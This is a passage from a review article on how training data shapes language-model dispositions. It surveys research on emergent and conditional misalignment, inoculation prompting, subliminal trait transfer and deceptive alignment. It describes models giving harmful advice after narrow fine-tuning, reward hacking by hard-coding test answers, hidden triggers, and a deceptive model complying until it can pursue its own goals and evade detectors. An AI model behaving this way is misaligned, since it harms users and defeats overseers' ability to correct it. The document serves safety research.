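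These results also do not show whether removing the incentive has a lasting effect, because Şahin and colleagues kept the mask in place throughout training. If they had lifted it after 5,000 steps, as Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty, the models would again have had a strong incentive to copy. Induction heads might then have formed within a few hundred steps, or the heads that suppress copying might have delayed them much longer.

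## Can changes to training data set a language model's dispositions?

The researchers who suppressed copying and syntactic attention knew which mechanism they wanted to remove and could look for it inside the network. Developers of language models also want to control dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as answering honestly or staying within the limits of a task. There is no agreed way to recognise a disposition inside a network, so researchers mostly ask a model many questions and grade its answers. They also have to test how far a change spreads beyond the situations in the new data and whether it lasts through later training.

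Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on choices between better and worse answers. Researchers can change the data at either stage or fine-tune the finished assistant. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, because pretraining is expensive.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

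In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on conversations in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

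At least two rules fit the training conversations equally well. A narrow rule is to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and a general one is to harm the user whatever the request. The spread of harmful behaviour beyond coding requests therefore suggests a bias towards something like the general rule.

Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports have the same effect, but the examples don't have to be harmful. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some emergent misalignment, while answers that expressed popular tastes didn't. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted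 answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from forgetting, because new training of any kind overwrites part of the earlier safety training.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn the general solution because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the evidence for this was that the general solution did better on measures of efficiency and stability. Generally, a solution is efficient if it fits the data well with a small change to the weights, and stable if small disturbances to the weights hardly raise its loss. The LLC measures something close to this kind of stability, so a Bayesian learner would also tend towards the general solution if both solutions fitted the data equally well.

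The general rule may be easier for a pretrained model to learn even if it isn't simpler in any absolute sense. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about villains, so a small change to the model's weights may be enough to make it write like one. A rule about being harmful only in code was probably much less useful for predicting that data.

If the general solution is so easy to reach, a different course of training shouldn't easily lead to the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They used several step-size schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the step size after lowering it, which might push a run into a different region of low loss. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on unrelated questions. The largest gap in behaviour between such runs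 shrank as they graded more answers, so it was probably mostly sampling noise. In most of the combinations of model and dataset they tested, broad misbehaviour increased as training loss fell.

This is modest evidence that training tends towards one kind of solution, because only the schedule varied and all the runs may have stayed in the same valley of the loss landscape. The experiment also can't show whether changing the data would produce the narrow rule.

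### How far the misbehaviour spreads

The misbehaviour is broad but uneven. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could predict which questions would bring out harmful answers before they fine-tuned the model. They recorded the original model's internal activity on each training prompt and averaged it to find the centre of the training data, μ. For a new question *x* with activity *h*(*x*), they defined the distance from the training data as

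*d*(*x*) = 1 − cos(*h*(*x*), μ).

The researchers fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each fine-tuned model then answered 822 questions that someone could plausibly answer harmfully, and another language model graded the harm from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the questions by their distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the grades in each group. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

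A correlation between group averages is usually stronger than one between single questions, because averaging removes much of the noise. The reported correlation also comes from the layer where it was strongest, although many layers showed the pattern. For the datasets of bad advice, questions closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. But closeness and open-endedness were not strongly linked for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

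The format of training examples affects a model's dispositions, as does their content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. With the same content, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. The standard test uses conversational questions, so the result fits the idea that behaviour spreads furthest to prompts that resemble the training examples. A developer could therefore change how far a disposition spreads by changing the format of the examples while keeping their content the same.

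Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on an evil persona. To test this, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the original models prompted to be evil. Distance predicted harm in the fine-tuned models but on average not in the prompted ones, where the mean correlation was −0.08. However, the correlations in the four prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the model at −0.66, the correlation was practically the same after fine-tuning. The evidence against the persona explanation is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

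Behaviour varied a great deal even among questions with the same meaning. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harm score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance didn't predict these changes, but the researchers did better by fitting a direction *v* in the original model's activity so that (*h* − μ)·*v* matched the harm scores on other questions as closely as possible. Across three models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes then ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and from 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. A tendency that depends so much on a meaningless token is hardly a stable disposition, and testing only one wording of each question could badly misjudge it.

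### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

A developer who finds harmful examples in a dataset might dilute them with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, with at least three seeds each. They then asked the eight questions that researchers commonly use to test for emergent misalignment. They asked them once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in a Python program, which resembles the coding examples. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

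| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

When only a tenth of the training data was harmless, the models almost passed the ordinary test. But even when four fifths was harmless, they often misbehaved if a question resembled the harmful examples. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, and it still appeared when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

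The insecure code and the harmless conversations looked very different, so the models may have easily learned separate behaviour for each. The researchers therefore also tried examples that were all recipes, which contained a poisonous ingredient if the dish was fish and were safe otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, and when the user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The misaligned behaviour appeared mostly when prompts involved the sea, but it extended well beyond recipes.

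On some questions, the rate of misbehaviour peaked at an intermediate proportion of insecure code and fell at higher proportions, so a model trained on less harmful data could misbehave more. To check this, the researchers trained models with six seeds at three of the proportions, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

### Repair by further training

Later training can hide misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard test, but prompts that resembled the coding examples still produced misaligned answers. Some effect of the insecure-code training therefore survived the second round of fine-tuning, even though models can drift back towards their pretrained behaviour after fine-tuning.

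Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. If this result had held up, developers could have used a little good data to protect a model from later harm.

But the good answers in their dataset were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. The experiment reproduced emergent misalignment, but the difference in length had produced the apparent resistance. Most of this evidence comes from one model and one dataset. The graders also used only the ordinary questions, so even a model that seemed repaired could have been conditionally misaligned.

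### The same bad examples with a different prompt

A developer can also leave the harmful answers in the data and change the prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer gives each training prompt an extra instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer fine-tunes the model on these prompts with the original answers, then uses it without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues first tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. Normal fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers inoculated the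 Spanish half, it reliably answered in French.

They propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. An invented example with a single token shows why this is plausible. Suppose the model gives the next Spanish token a probability of 1% under a normal prompt and 90% after the instruction. Its loss on that token, −ln *p*, falls from about 4.6 to 0.1. The gradient for the model's score on the correct token has size 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The push to produce Spanish is therefore about ten times weaker, although the correct answer hasn't changed. The push to use capitals stays strong, because the instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely.

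Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts also almost eliminated emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, unpopular tastes, and reward hacking (answers that score well without properly doing the task). The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, so inoculation brought the developer much closer to the narrow solution without removing any examples.

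The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similar instruction about coding that didn't mention flaws had no such effect. In a further test, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Afterwards, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did. A second name, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well. So what the model learns from an example depends partly on the associations it already has.

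In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied smaller open models in four settings, mostly with at least five seeds each. In one setting, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before fine-tuning. The researchers think the model learned to follow instructions and write proper code without learning to cheat.

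They also suggest choosing an instruction by how much it brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Instructions that brought it out more usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small differences in wording could matter a lot. In tests of preventing a model from agreeing with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

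The unwanted behaviour can still be triggered after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself became a trigger for misalignment. Harmless prompts of a similar form also triggered it, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, under conditions probably closer to these milder cases.

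Inoculating only some of the data may limit such side effects. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares ways to train on datasets in which 5% of the examples are clean and the rest mix a wanted trait with an unwanted one. On average across six setups with three seeds each, giving the clean examples an ordinary prompt instead of the inoculation prompt preserved more of the wanted trait and reduced the unwanted one. Using varied ordinary prompts reduced the unwanted trait further. But in one setup, involving a poetic style, a single ordinary prompt made the unwanted trait more common.

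### Stories about well-behaved AI

Before post-training, a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about AI systems, including science fiction and research on AI systems that deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether such text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then trained them on another 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text.

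One model was trained on the unmodified data. Another was trained on data filtered to remove text about AI, using a list of blocked terms. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other text filled the gap. The data for two more models included millions of added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faced a difficult choice. The AI always chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

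They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options. For example, an AI system that is designing its successor can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents described situations similar to the scenarios taken from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for the scenarios taken from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned option at these rates before post-training:

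| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, which spread to the textbook scenarios even though there were no documents for them. The spread was limited, since these scenarios had the same format and covered similar risks. Guessing would give 50%, so the unmodified model's 45% may reflect indifference between the options more than a tendency to misbehave. The aligned documents clearly changed how the models completed such scenarios, but how a model would act during a long task with real tools is unknown, because models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to test it.

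The difference lasted through post-training on more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. Neither dataset was aimed at the risks in the scenarios, though, so more targeted post-training might have closed the gap.

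The timing of the documents also seems to have influenced this disposition. Before post-training, half a billion tokens of aligned examples in the last 1% of training changed the models more than 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole run. After post-training, the rates were 15.2% for late examples and 13.2% for examples throughout. In the experiments with blurred photographs, by contrast, early data had the most effect.

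All of these comparisons are weakened by having only one training run per condition. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so repeating it with other seeds would have been very expensive. The published error bars reflect different wordings of the questions. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but that evidence is mostly about general behaviour and may not cover dispositions like these. The seed is unlikely to explain differences as large as 45% against 9%, but it could explain the rise from 45% to 51%.

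Training on the aligned documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. More importantly, the documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data. A disposition can therefore survive ordinary post-training and still be changed by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data.

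### When removing bad text backfires

Filtering training data can limit what a model knows. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed hazardous knowledge from pretraining data to build safeguards that resist tampering. As Tice and colleagues describe the result, strict filtering can leave a model ignorant of the targeted technical topics. This limits the model's capabilities without showing control over its dispositions, because a model that can't explain how to make a weapon may still be willing to do so. Filtering also gives little indication of what the model would do with knowledge it gained later.

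Removing bad examples from the training data can have mixed effects on a model's dispositions. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models pretrained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising it. A model meant to moderate online discussions may therefore need some toxic text in its training data.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also studies how toxic pretraining data affects models after post-training. Models trained on more toxic text initially produced more of it. But they represented toxicity more separately from other features, and standard methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. This separation may make toxicity easier for later training to target, which would explain why models that were more toxic at first could give better results afterward. Too much toxic text, however, could make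 toxicity harder to control.

After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option less often than the unmodified model did. But when Tice and colleagues concentrated misaligned stories late in training, some of the harm persisted through post-training. The same kind of text can therefore help or hurt, depending on when the model is trained on it. A developer who judged the data only by the pretrained model's behaviour could be wrong about whether it would make the final model better or worse.

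### Traits that pass through numbers

In all of these experiments, a person reading the data could see what the researchers had changed. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case where a reader couldn't, which they called subliminal learning. They told one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "cat" more often than it had before fine-tuning. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

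Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset. Such experiments usually use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *W*₀ is an original table of weights, α sets the size of the addition, and *B* and *A* are two narrow tables. The rank *r* is their width. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts only 64,000.

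The effect depended on the rank. When the teacher's trait was a preference for wolves, students named wolves in 1.0% of their answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The rank with the strongest effect varied by animal. Full fine-tuning produced no effect. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks, the easiest way to imitate the teacher's choice of digits also gives the student the trait.

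How often students named wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When the prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, students named wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. When it said ChatGPT in training but Qwen in testing, the figure was never above 1.0%. Much of the variation also came from which numbers the teacher happened to generate, and much less came from the seed used to train the student.

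The word "artifact" in the title may be too strong. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, so an effect that needs LoRA can still cause problems. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. OpenAI hasn't published how that service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies. The results on open models do show that the transfer is fragile, so a developer could hardly rely on it to install a disposition. But anyone who checks only the visible content of training data could miss the transfer completely.

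### Changed behaviour and changed mechanisms

Most of the evidence above consists of models' answers to questions. These answers show that training data can change what models do, but establishing that it also changes their mechanisms requires evidence from inside the network, which is much scarcer and often disputed.

The best-known evidence from inside models concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared averages of models' internal activity to find a direction associated with misaligned answers. The directions were very similar across models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, with most cosine similarities above 0.8. This suggested that networks converge on one representation of misalignment whatever the data.

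Li and colleagues got a similar result only when the datasets had a similar form. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, even the directions for bad medical advice and the same advice in code format had a similarity of only 0.46.

They also tested whether removing either direction would have the same effect. To remove a direction *u* of length 1 from the network's activity *h*, they replaced *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28%.

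This is good evidence against a single direction that controls misalignment in every model, but weaker evidence that the models use different mechanisms. A direction computed as a difference between averages reflects everything that changes along with misalignment, including how much an answer looks like code. Two models that share a mechanism could therefore still yield different directions.

Evidence about when the internal change happens has also been hard to reproduce. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of the LoRA weights turns suddenly at the point where a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues replicated the behaviour but not this internal sign of it. At each point in training, they compared the change in the weights over the previous five steps with the change over the next five. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the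 rise in misalignment, and it didn't return in later phases, when the model's behaviour changed again.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on a new prompt with its activity on the inoculated training prompts. The more similar the activity, the more strongly the new prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour. Similarity of activity predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The pattern held for two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. It supports the view that inoculation makes the behaviour depend on context without removing the means to produce it. But the evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't change the activity to test whether the behaviour would change too.

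Nief and colleagues came closest to showing a mechanism by intervening on the model. When they switched the LoRA weights on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When they switched the weights on everywhere except at that word, the preference nearly vanished. They then copied internal activity from the early layers of a fine-tuned student into an unmodified model with a different prompt, and the preference appeared there too. Training had evidently tied the preference to a particular word, which explains why changing the prompt could make it disappear. These experiments locate the change but don't explain how numbers came to encode a preference for cats.

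Behavioural evidence can also suggest more internal structure than it establishes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many choices between outcomes and tested whether a utility function could describe the answers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and it describes a model's answers if the model consistently chooses the outcome with the higher number. They report that more capable models have more coherent preferences, which they describe as emergent value systems.

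Coherent choices don't show that a model contains anything like a table of values. They also don't show that different models have converged on the same preferences, since two models could each rank a hundred outcomes with perfect consistency but in opposite orders. To test whether preferences become more alike with scale, researchers would have to compare the rankings of different models. Even then, the rankings could be alike because the models shared training text or had similar post-training, and not because models tend towards a common set of values.

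The scores of the models trained on stories about aligned AI are similarly ambiguous. These models may have learned what an AI system typically chooses in a written scenario, or a broader tendency that would also guide their actions. Tice and colleagues have released the models, which share an architecture and differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on, so that other researchers can compare their internals.

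## What would control over dispositions require in frontier training?

Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems had effects that lasted through ordinary post-training but did not protect against a small harmful dataset. Whether this counts as control depends on what a developer needs. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, need a great deal of control because these models can work on long tasks with real tools and little supervision.

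### Five tests

Suppose a user asks an agent, a model that acts through software tools, to repair one program. While working, the agent comes across a password that would let it change another. A developer who claims that training data controls whether the agent stays within its task should be able to show five things:

1. The disposition can be specified and measured.
2. Some change to the available data produces it.
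3. The change leaves other important properties alone.
4. The disposition survives later training.
5. Repeating the training produces it again.

To measure respect for scope, the developer has to turn it into cases that someone can grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a frontier model, includes tests of whether the model respects automatic reviews and warnings, and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, during difficult problems. But a model that recognises honeypots can score well without having the disposition, so the developer also needs evidence that good scores don't just reflect an ability to spot tests.

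Suitable data may be hard to find. Wang and Murfet's method shows that some targets can't be reached with any mixture of the available data. The developer wants the agent to leave the password alone even when nobody is checking, but a person or program checks every attempt that gets graded. The developer can build tasks that look unsupervised, but the result then depends on whether the agent can tell them apart from tasks that really are unsupervised.

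Attempts to control dispositions can easily cause side effects. An agent that asks permission before every step never exceeds its scope, but it is useless for long tasks. The developer wants an agent that persists when a program crashes but stops when a rule forbids the next step, although both are obstacles to finishing the job.

Later training can undo the result. If the developer teaches the agent to respect scope and then rewards it for completing hard tasks, any reward it earns by using the password works against the earlier lesson. The order of these stages could matter as much as their content.

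The last requirement on the list is that the wanted disposition appear in nearly every run. A recipe that works in nine runs out of ten leaves a 10% chance of failure for a company that trains its final model once. The company could accept that risk only if it could reliably detect the failure with its measurements.

### What path dependence would mean for a developer

If path dependence is high, checks during training would be more valuable, because researchers could look for signs of dishonesty while the model was still fairly simple and expect what they found to persist. Biderman and colleagues cite a somewhat encouraging 2023 study of memorisation, in which partly trained versions of a model were better predictors of what the finished model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. If path dependence is low, a late reorganisation of the network could remove an honest disposition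 that had looked stable for most of the run.

If training is highly path dependent, a few well-chosen examples near the start could influence everything that follows, but badly chosen ones could do lasting harm. Training against a fault halfway through might still produce only a superficial fix that later stages erase. If path dependence is low, early interventions matter less, whether they help or harm, and the developer has to change whatever determines the final result.

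Low path dependence, however, would make a safe recipe easy for other laboratories to copy. Under high path dependence, a laboratory that copied a recipe but implemented some details differently could get a model with different dispositions. It might at least notice if those details also affected the model's abilities. But low path dependence would also mean that a flaw in the standard recipe appeared in every laboratory's models, so using a competitor's model to check for the flaw would help little.

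Developers could rely on early checks if a model's dispositions midway through a training run predicted its dispositions at the end, and they could reuse a training recipe if the results of one run predicted those of the next. Control would be hardest if neither prediction worked.

### A model that behaves well for the wrong reason

These checks would need to catch deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger defines in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, as the case where a model looks aligned in training because looking aligned serves some other goal. This is narrower than dishonesty. He borrows an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, and some will say whatever pleases the child. A deceptively aligned model is like a third group, who want the company for their own purposes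 and will behave perfectly until they have it.

Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want in order to do well. Three kinds of model could then behave identically throughout training. An internally aligned model has the developers' goals built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and complies for now so that training won't change that goal. All three have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

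For high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes by which training might reach each kind:

- Early in training, the model picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there.
- Internal alignment requires training to perfect these stand-ins before the model understands that it is in training. This order is unlikely, because each refinement brings a smaller gain and learning about the world pays better.
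- Corrigible alignment requires training to replace the stand-ins with a pointer to what the model knows about the developers' wishes. A slightly wrong pointer costs performance, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother. Correcting it takes many small steps.
- Deceptive alignment requires only that the existing goals become long-term. A model that understands training can then work out that compliance will help it reach those goals later. Its performance improves at once, and training has no further reason to correct the goals.

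If path dependence is low, the route training takes doesn't affect the result, so Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. Internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive models all need much the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan. An internally aligned model must also store a full description of the intended goal, and a corrigible model must store a precise pointer to it. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out what the developers want when it needs to, so its description needn't grow as the intended goal becomes more complicated. Working this out takes extra reasoning each time, so a bias towards fast computation would make a deceptive model less likely. Hubinger expects that bias to be too weak, because developers build larger models so that they can compute more.

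His best guess is that training favours deception in both cases, though he doesn't know by how much. He measures the gap in bits. With a gap of 10 bits, deception would be about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely as the alternative, and a modest change to training might overcome it. With a gap of 10,000 bits, developers would have to fundamentally redesign training.

These arguments are much less secure than the bracket and grammar results. They assume that models contain a goal, a store of knowledge and a planner that one can describe separately, which Hubinger himself calls a simplification. The saving in the simplicity argument might also be small, because a deceptive model must locate the developers' wishes within its knowledge to comply convincingly, and an aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal. Counting possible goals also doesn't show how many weight settings produce each one,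 which nobody has measured.

Some critics reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deceptive alignment requires four foundational properties, the first of which is goal-directed behaviour. He expects developers to keep pretraining models and then train them to follow directions within ethical limits. Hubinger also thought that pretraining alone probably wouldn't produce deception, because predicting text is such a simple objective. He was more concerned about later training towards complicated goals such as human approval.

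If deceptive alignment did arise, catching one example might not help much. Retraining could remove the deception or make the model more careful about when to reveal it. Hubinger expects the model to become more careful, whatever the degree of path dependence, because a little more caution is a smaller change than a new goal. He would rather use interpretability early, before the model has any reason to deceive. That plan works best under high path dependence, where what researchers find early still matters at the end of training. But high path dependence also leaves a deceptive model stuck with the goals it happened to acquire. Under low path dependence, later training might replace those goals, but only if it ultimately favors better ones.

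### Few runs, many stages and data the model makes itself

Nobody can train a frontier model 100 times, as Wang and Murfet did with their bracket networks, and even Tice and colleagues made only one run per condition. If a recipe succeeds in all of *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If three runs out of three succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5%, a developer would need 59 successful runs with no failures. Both figures assume that the tests detect every failure.

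Developers can get around part of this problem by pretraining one model and repeating only the much cheaper post-training, which shows how far the disposition varies from that starting point. They can also study many small models and extrapolate. Extrapolation works well for loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Dispositions may be harder to extrapolate, since Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models trained from different seeds split into clusters with different behaviour near the point where an ability emerges. Small models that are all on one side of that point could give a misleadingly consistent forecast.

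Reinforcement learning adds a source of path dependence that ordinary pretraining lacks. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data at each step come from the model's own behaviour, so *D* depends on the current weights, which depend on earlier data. A reply in the 2022 debate about path dependence argued that this loop would be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. If so, the degree to which training data control the learned mechanisms could differ between pretraining and the stages that turn a model into an agent.

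A classic probability problem shows how training an agent on its own rewarded actions can amplify early chance differences. An urn holds one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of white balls settles in every run, but the final value differs from run to run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Early draws have the most influence. The draws could represent an agent's choices during training, with white for asking permission and black for going ahead without it. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, it rewards both, and identical setups could produce agents with very different habits. A fixed dataset with equal numbers of each choice would stay balanced.

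Practical algorithms usually compare each reward with an average, which weakens this effect when both actions earn the same. But training still can't reward an action the model never tries. If early training has reduced the chance of asking permission to one in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of including even one request. A later change in the reward would have almost no requests to reinforce. Developers can add examples of the missing behaviour by hand if they know it is missing.

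### Steering while training is under way

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes replacing this kind of guesswork with measurement during training, an approach it calls intentional design. The essay compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, where the operator fixes the settings in advance and sees the result afterwards. In a closed loop, the operator takes measurements along the way and uses them to make the next adjustment. This would be especially useful in reinforcement learning, where developers can't read the data beforehand because the model produces it during training.

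The essay's example is a text that does simple arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate these lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activity into directions with readable labels. For each direction *f*ᵢ, it computes

*s*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ᵢ(*t*) (*f*ᵢ · *g*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *a*ᵢ(*t*) is how active the direction is at token *t*, and *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's activity there. The size of *s*ᵢ indicates how strongly the text bears on that direction. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate style, or even use the text to train the style away. For dispositions, a language model with a written set of principles could make this choice for every training example.

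Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the data still favour pirate speech and the network learns to represent it another way. Goodfire therefore makes it a rule not to fight gradient descent. The experiments on induction heads support this rule. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern, the models learned to copy through a neighbouring mechanism. The essay says that other algorithms avoid the problem and names patterning as one of its inspirations. It also concedes that current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours and small circuits.

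Its main evidence concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that reads internal activity, to detect them and used its output as a reward. To keep the model from learning to fool the probe, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose internal activity training couldn't alter. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations, kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and left the probe able to detect hallucinations in the trained model. These are a company's results for its own method, and hallucinations are a favourable case because people can often check whether a statement is true. It is much harder to get reliable labels for whether a model would exceed its scope when it thought nobody would notice.

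More generally, critics of using interpretability in training worry that if developers train a model until an internal detector stops reporting deception, they can no longer use that detector as an independent check. Hubinger warned that both gradient descent and a deceptive model could defeat such tools, and that researchers would first need to understand why each update changes the model as it does. Goodfire suggests using methods that need little compute during training and keeping different, more compute-intensive ones for the final test. That seems sensible, but Goodfire acknowledges that methods which share an assumption about how networks represent information could fail together. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier run.

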